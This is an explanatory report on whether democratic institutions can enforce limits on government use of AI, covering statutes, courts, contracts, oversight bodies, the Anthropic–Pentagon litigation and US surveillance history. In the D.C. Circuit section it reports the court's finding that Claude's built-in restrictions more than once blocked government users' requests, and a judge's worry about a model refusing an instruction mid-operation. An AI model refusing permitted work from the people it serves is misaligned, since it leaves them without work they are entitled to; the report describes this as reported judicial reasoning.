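# Can democratic institutions set enforceable limits on government use of AI in time?

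## What makes a limit on government enforceable, and why timing matters

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch public places, propose military targets, guide policing and immigration enforcement, and decide who receives welfare payments. Laws, court orders, contracts and internal policies limit that use, but they differ greatly in strength. A limit is enforceable when someone outside the body it binds can invoke it and breaking it has a consequence. A promise that an agency makes to itself and can withdraw on its own is therefore not enforceable.

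A government agency can fine a company that breaks a rule, and the police and courts can enforce the fine. But a government that breaks a rule on its own use of AI often wrote the rule, has its own lawyers' interpretation of it, and employs the people who would have to enforce it. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) describes this as a general feature of constitutional and international law, which both govern the state but have no higher power that can force it to comply. The paper notes that the same gap affects ordinary statutes and contracts when a government is a party to them. It borrows a question from the political theorist Stephen Holmes: "why do people with guns obey people without guns?" Goldsmith and Levinson treat this as a puzzle about how such law works, not as proof that it is worthless.

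### The four tools

Democracies have four main tools for limiting government use of AI: statutes and control of spending, judicial review, contract terms, and oversight bodies. The examples here are American, but Britain, the European Union, the Netherlands and Australia have versions of all four.

Statutes have the widest reach, because a statute can bind every agency at once, outlast a change of government, forbid a use outright, and include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue when someone breaks the law. Legislators can also enforce limits through their control of spending, because an agency cannot run a programme without money. When the Department of Commerce threatened to withhold records from its inspector general, Congress used the funding of the department's chief legal office to make it hand them over, according to Just Security, a US law and policy site. But statutes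 depend on the executive to carry them out, and the executive is usually the first to decide what their terms mean. Passing a statute against a president's wishes is also hard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch has noted that Congress may need a veto-proof supermajority to take regulatory power back from agencies that a president controls.

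Judicial review lets a court declare a government use of AI unlawful and issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. But courts act only when someone brings a case, and that person needs standing, the legal right to sue, which usually means showing personal harm. People may never find out that a secret system has watched them, and so may never bring a case.

A win in court can also be suspended on appeal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. Two of them sued in February. On 21 May a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled the dismissals unlawful, although his injunction did not cover the president, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025). The D.C. Circuit appeals court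 suspended the ruling 41 days later in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court decided that case on 29 June 2026, about seventeen months after the dismissals.

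Contract terms can settle, before delivery, what an AI system will and will not do. The US Department of Defense buys so much technology that its contract requirements can also become de facto rules well beyond the military, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) pointed out. But *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains why these terms are hard to enforce against the government. A contract binds only those who sign it, so a person the system wrongly tracks will generally have no claim under it. Under the standard US procurement rules, the government can end a contract at its convenience or order changes to it, while a supplier that objects must usually keep working and claim money later. Many military AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and give the supplier only the remedies it negotiated.

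A supplier may be able to withdraw its product, but by then the use it objected to has already happened. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, sees more promise in technical controls, such as filters run by the supplier, because they can block a use as it happens. But the customer has to tolerate these controls, and the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic arose when Anthropic insisted on limits that the Pentagon did not want.

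Oversight bodies can see things that courts and legislators cannot. Inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to US federal agencies, hire their own staff and have access to agency records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They issue findings and recommendations, but the agency decides whether to act on them. They can also be removed. Trump fired 18 of them in January 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee protested, pointing out that Congress was entitled to 30 days' notice. Separate firings left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with one member. It needs three to conduct oversight, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

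*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court case that delayed the privacy board's appeal, has since weakened the legal position of many such bodies. Six of the nine justices held that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service expects the same to apply to members of dozens of commissions that wield executive power. The Court did not define the limits of that power, which leaves some doubt about whether the ruling covers bodies that only investigate and report.

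Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result on democratic grounds. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes him as saying that only removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Judge Walton had taken the opposite view of the privacy board, writing in a passage quoted by Newsday that removal at will would make it "beholden to the very authority" it oversees. Roberts's argument is weakest for secret programmes, because voters cannot punish a president for something they do not know about.

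Congress could respond with procedural rules such as quorums, which the Congressional Research Service mentions. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present before a body acts. This requirement restrains a regulator, because an empty commission cannot regulate, but it also makes a watchdog easier to disable. The privacy board's quorum requirement allowed a few dismissals to stop its oversight.

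### Six questions to ask of any limit

Each tool fails in its own way, so whether a limit is called a law, a policy or a contract is a poor guide to its strength. The answers to six questions are a better guide.

1. Whom does it bind? A statute may cover a whole government or exempt the military and the intelligence services. A contract covers its parties, and an internal policy covers only the officials below whoever issued it.
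2. Who can see a breach? A person who loses a benefit may have no idea that software made the decision. If only the agency itself holds the records, a breach can continue for years without anyone outside knowing.
3. Who can act on one? Seeing a breach and having the power to respond are different things. An inspector general may find a violation and be unable to stop it, while a citizen with every reason to sue may lack standing.
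4. What is the remedy? An injunction can end a practice. Damages compensate for it afterwards, and a critical report may change nothing.
5. Who can waive or rewrite the rule? If the official who wants to use the system can also grant the waiver (a permission to depart from the rule), the limit is close to voluntary.
6. How long passed between the first use and a working limit? The count starts when the government first uses the system, whatever the date of the first bill or lawsuit, and it stops only when a limit is in force. Judge Walton's ruling was in force for 41 days.

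### Why timing matters

The sixth question matters mainly because technology keeps changing. When it changes faster than the law that governs it, the resulting gap is called the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects arguments that this gap is widening. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that fields such as computing are growing exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades. This leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under none.

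One of Marchant's examples concerns air pollution. Congress tied its clean-up requirements to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Any update would make the requirements absurd, and anyone who expected science to advance could have foreseen this. To make law quicker or more adaptable, Marchant proposes expedited rule-making, compulsory reviews, sunset clauses (which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it), and rules that state principles instead of technical detail.

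Gaps in the law create an additional problem when the government is the user. Some contracts contain an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use an AI model for anything the law does not forbid, including uses the law does not address.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Faster legislation does not remove this dilemma, because a quick law may target the wrong harm. Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling stress his advice to keep several technical options open, so that nobody relies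 on just one, and to manage entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to remove.

Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but does not make control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds a good deal of success in some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Millions of dirty cars reached the roads before regulators began to clean them up, but the regulators did catch up. Control was easiest where people already understood how the harm arose, and hardest where a technology had broad, loosely defined capabilities or where the harm depended on how people and institutions responded to it.

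Government AI has both of those difficult features, and a third that industrial pollution mostly lacks: the agencies that would have to restrain the technology are among the interests that grow up around it and defend it. The article also counts catching up late as success only if the damage has not become irreversible in the meantime. A wrongly collected debt can meet that condition because the government can repay the money, but an air strike cannot be undone.

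A government can now come to depend on an AI system in less than a year. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. By March 2026, according to Washington Post reporting that Tillipman cites, Anthropic's model Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran. It did so under a deployment separate from that agreement, on a system built by the software company Palantir. Commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it if Anthropic pulled out.

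Six months later Congress was still looking for any agreement on AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described bills that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models or have the Energy Department test for loss of control. As of mid-September, none had enough support to pass. The bills dealt with the companies that build AI and largely did not address government use.

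### The main positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do, and some think existing law is enough. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power, though he was referring to AI companies. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon applies the idea to government use by tying its limits on surveillance to laws already in force, such as the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. This view has some merit, because such laws bind the government whatever a contract contains, and a general principle still applies when technology changes. But someone has to interpret these laws, and when the government uses AI, it is the first and often the only judge of what they allow.

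Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, and that a purchasing process cannot. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) found significant gaps in existing law on domestic surveillance with AI and on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action. New statutes face the pacing problem, since a use that no law forbids stays lawful until the legislature acts.

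A third view is that suppliers should not bind an elected government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied it in January 2026, when he ordered that Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. His memo emphasized the need for speed, but democratic theory offers a better argument. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that companies that write rules for public life lack authorisation from the people subject to them, however fair the companies' procedures. An essay on Lawfare, a national security law site, adds the practical argument that a future president should be free to drop a supplier that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Abiri also expects the state to give reasons that people can understand and to submit to independent review, so his argument counts against limits that companies write alone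 but doesn't support a government that wants no limits.

The most pessimistic position is that democratic control of AI is structurally impossible. Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues this in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. In Veitch's account, companies first develop AI within the law and with its help, since the law protects their property and trade secrets. Governments then build the systems into defence, health care and tax administration until withdrawal becomes very difficult. As the systems become more autonomous, their actions stop fitting the categories of legal and illegal, because legal rules address persons who can form intentions and fear sanctions. No court can usefully try or imprison an AI agent. Veitch calls this condition "a-legality".

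Veitch argues that elections do not help because democratic constitutions shield private property from majorities, so voters have never had much power over the owners of important technologies. He thinks authoritarian governments do no better in the long run, since threats and appeals to loyalty do not work on software. He considers the objection that law has changed before. English law, for example, gave a married woman no protection against rape by her husband until the 1990s. He replies that a comparable change for AI would mean giving up property, individual rights and the other foundations of law in a capitalist economy.

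That reply claims too much. A rule can forbid a police force to scan faces in a crowd without changing property law. A limit on government use binds the minister, agency or officer who deploys the software, and courts know how to give orders to those people. It does not have to bind the software itself. Veitch is more persuasive where people are less involved, as when AI agents do work that officials used to do and no identifiable person has made the decision. He is also right that law can authorise arbitrary power as well as restrain it, and he points to the European Union's decision to leave military, defence and national security uses out of its AI Act. One limit that held against an unwilling government would refute the claim that such limits are impossible, but it would take many more to show that they usually arrive in time.

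## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits written into a contract

A contract can limit a government's use of an AI system as soon as it takes effect, without waiting for a legislature or a court. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits stayed in place until the Pentagon decided to stop buying AI on such terms. It then excluded Anthropic, and the company sued. Two federal courts reached opposite results, but neither decided whether the Pentagon had to respect the limits, because Anthropic's lawsuits were about the exclusion.

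### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through platforms run by other companies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and the $200 million agreement followed in July 2025. Anthropic set looser terms for military users than for commercial ones. By January 2026 the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

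The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

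Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of 9 January 2026 extended this demand to every supplier. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would not need to requisition a product that was too dangerous to use.

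Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

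### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Congress wrote different definitions into them and assigned challenges to different courts. Section 3252, from the 2011 defence policy act, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. A company can challenge its exclusion in a federal trial court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco.

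The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, which includes the words "any person" and "manipulate". A company excluded under the act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit appeals court, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction within 17 days, on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation while the case went on. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still change suppliers by lawful means. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin described the disagreement over Claude's uses as part of an important public debate, which she did not try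 to settle. The government appealed in April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On 27 August Lin decided the case without a trial, because she found no material dispute about the facts. Her 59-page order rests mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for their speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

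The government said it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin rejected this explanation for several reasons. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and recorded no supply-chain concern. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. Lin pointed out that, by that reasoning, Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

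The government's conduct also weakened its case. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was deploying for cyber defence. Lin did not believe that officials would have done this with a company they thought might sabotage them.

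She also found that section 3252 did not fit the facts. Congress had aimed it at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

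Finally, Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the company's answer before acting. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company" without such notice. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no steps or only interim ones.

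The breadth of the measures is the best evidence for her finding of retaliation. Fear of sabotage in weapons systems does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. Her finding is weaker for the designation, because Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February had tied the designation to the contract term. Anthropic might have received the same designation if it had refused without speaking publicly.

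### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington saw the case differently from the start, and on 8 April they declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while they considered the case. Their order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. The exclusion therefore stayed in force throughout the case.

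On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. Katsas read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

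Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that a model could do serious harm by refusing an instruction in the middle of an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

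The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, because a detailed inquiry would have brought delay and expense. It also held that the need to act quickly justified giving notice afterwards. Any error in skipping earlier notice was harmless, in the majority's view, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and confirmed the exclusion on 3 June. On speech, the court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected, but found that the company was excluded because it refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

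Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate", which appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage", also referred to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

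The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin focused on the usage policy, which Anthropic could not enforce technically, and on the Claude models already running on Pentagon systems, which it could not change. Katsas was more concerned with how Anthropic would train future versions. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer may be unable to change a deployed model but still decide how the next one behaves.

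The problem with Katsas's reading is its breadth. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so if motive is irrelevant, the secretary could make a similar finding about almost any of them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

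### What remained in force

The D.C. Circuit did not overrule Lin. It said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under section 3252, because that law has a narrower definition.

| Measure or limit | Position after 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin's order stops the agencies that acted on it from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin's order blocks it |
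| Designation under section 3252 | Lin's order sets it aside |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law | In force, for the Pentagon and for contractors' work on its systems |
| Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare | No court has ordered the Pentagon to accept them |

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to compete for other federal work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business, though some may decide it is safer not to. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion may therefore have some of the effect of the wider ban that Lin blocked.

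More rulings are likely. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

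The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the proceedings, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction had been on hold pending a D.C. Circuit ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal Lin's August decision too.

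### What OpenAI and others accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. One was Elon Musk's xAI, which had accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, Axios reported that month. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI published extracts from its Pentagon contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After public criticism, the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...". That amendment also covers tracking people with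 personal data bought from commercial sellers.

These terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but Anthropic's limits applied even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control, and one source of such rules is the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot weaken it. But this is not explicit in the published sentence on weapons, which the Pentagon would be the first to interpret. The surveillance clause is firmer, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for the system to gather information about Americans by accident.

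OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would run the models in the cloud, operate its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. It also said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Amodei dismissed the announced safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his employees.

The filters are the kind of technical control that Tillipman prefers to contract terms, and Anthropic had none on Claude Gov. But a filter can check only the request, which often does not show the legal authority or operation behind it. Filters also raise a legal problem under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because a supplier that can reliably block a military use can also deny the product's function, which is the risk that Katsas found in Anthropic. A more effective technical safeguard may therefore fit his definition better.

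### Should a supplier be able to bind an elected government?

Even if the Pentagon is wrong about surveillance or weapons, it can still argue that the decision belongs to the government. In a democracy, voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and courts interpret them. If all of them permit a military operation, a company's executives have no public mandate to prevent it. Katsas made this point when he wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of new technology.

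The argument becomes stronger as the armed forces come to depend on a product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he said in a statement published by AFPI that it could not expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A commander in combat may not have time to ask a company for an exception to its limits, but Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request one.

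Anthropic's supporters can answer that a contractual limit is not a veto, because it binds the customer only if the customer agrees to it. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years, and nothing prevented it from buying from someone else. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The government's argument is therefore a good reason to change suppliers, but a poor reason to tell the rest of the government and every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

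A maker may also know better than its customer what a product can do safely. This supports Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons, which rested on Claude's unreliability and could in principle end as the model improved. It gives less support to the ban on mass surveillance, since Claude might do that job well. That ban was a political judgement about what the state should do with a capable tool, so the objection that nobody elected Anthropic is stronger there.

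The word "lawful" also does little to limit the government while the government is the first to judge what counts as lawful. The next section explains how much the law on surveillance leaves open. Hegseth also introduced the "any lawful use" term by memorandum, without a vote in Congress, which weakens the democratic argument for the government's side.

### What a contract term can do

Lin's order describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could act on a breach only if it found out about it, and it had almost no way of doing so. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for each one. Much of the use also went through other contractors, so Anthropic depended on them for information.

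Anthropic is known to have asked about a use of its technology only once, concerning the January 2026 operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the company raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the question as evidence that Anthropic might cause its software to stop working. Suppliers have a reason not to ask about uses if asking can count as evidence of a security threat.

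Even a supplier that discovers a breach may be unable to stop it. Once a Claude model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The company could refuse to provide new versions, or sue, but the existing model would keep working in the meantime.

A supplier that runs the service itself has more power, as Microsoft showed in 2025. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, which it could do without approval from a court or regulator.

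Microsoft's enforcement of its own terms also had limits, and it could not stop the surveillance. The unit had been using the system since 2022, and Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed it. Microsoft's privacy commitments barred its staff from looking at the customer's data, so they reviewed the company's own business records instead. An earlier review, completed in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft cut off the services, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud.

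Anthropic's limits also end when the Pentagon changes suppliers, because they applied to Claude and do not carry over to the model that replaces it. What the Pentagon may do then depends on the next supplier's terms, which must allow any lawful use under Hegseth's January order. A contractual limit would hold across the market only if every capable supplier insisted on it, and several would not.

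### The government's other leverage

A government can also pressure a supplier through powers unrelated to a particular contract. When Trump announced the phase-out, he told Anthropic to be helpful during it or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened the company's sales to private customers as well as to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. A company that would give up a contract to defend a limit might still drop the limit if it risked losing a large part of its business.

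The government also used export controls against Anthropic. These restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the first use of export controls on an AI model. The restrictions covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended its own access as well as the public's.

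The forum post argues that the government singled Anthropic out, whether through ignorance or malice. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. The post is sympathetic to Anthropic and does not prove that officials were retaliating for the contract dispute. OpenAI also came under pressure, and initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order Trump signed that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

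Anthropic got its models back on 1 July, less than three weeks after the withdrawal. Its challenge to the Pentagon's exclusion, filed in March, was still undecided.

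## What surveillance law already permits

No federal statute bans mass surveillance as such, and agencies can lawfully gather a great deal about people they do not suspect of anything. When Anthropic insisted on its own ban on mass surveillance, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to The Independent's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. He was right only about some methods, such as tapping Americans' phones without a court order.

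Congress has been trying to control secret electronic surveillance for about fifty years, much longer than it has tried to control AI. Its record gives some idea of how long a democracy takes to limit a power the public cannot see.

### From copied telegrams to a secret court

In August 1945 US Army intelligence persuaded three telegraph companies to hand over copies of international telegrams. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the programme and ran it without warrants until 1975. From the 1960s the NSA also searched its intercepts for the names of more than a thousand Americans, including civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. In the same period the FBI ran covert operations against domestic political groups, and the CIA opened Americans' mail.

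The public learned little of this until December 1974, when the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement. The Senate set up an investigating committee a month later under Senator Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee held hearings through 1975 and published its final report in April 1976. Church warned that the NSA's technology "could be turned around on the American people". Documents released in 2013 showed that the agency's watchlist had included Church.

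Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The Supreme Court had already required warrants for wiretaps in domestic security cases in 1972, but left open what the rules were for surveillance of foreign powers. FISA created a special court for those cases. The Chief Justice selects its judges from other federal courts. To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government must show this court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government's lawyers.

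FISA makes unauthorised surveillance a crime and lets its victims sue, but outside criminal prosecutions the government rarely tells them they were surveilled. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a later surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. The Court held that they lacked standing, so it never ruled on whether the surveillance was constitutional.

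### The phone records programme

In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance outside FISA. The agency began intercepting some international calls without court orders and collecting records of Americans' domestic calls in bulk. These records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

The New York Times exposed the wiretapping in December 2005. Congress then authorised much of it, first temporarily in 2007 and then in a 2008 law that also protected the phone companies from lawsuits.

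The collection of phone records lasted longer. In 2006 the government persuaded the FISA court to approve it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let agencies obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. The court accepted that every American's call records were relevant because the records investigators needed were somewhere among them. Although the statute was public, only a few people knew how the court had interpreted it. USA Today reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting call records, but officials would not confirm it. In June 2013 the Guardian proved it by publishing one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

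The government's privacy oversight board, which has since lost most of its members, reported on the programme in January 2014. It found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised the collection. The section expired on 1 June, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The act left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them by a specific term, such as a phone number. It also let the FISA court hear from independent lawyers and required the government to publish versions of the court's important opinions. The bulk collection stopped that November.

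| Practice | Began | Became public | Congress acted | Result |
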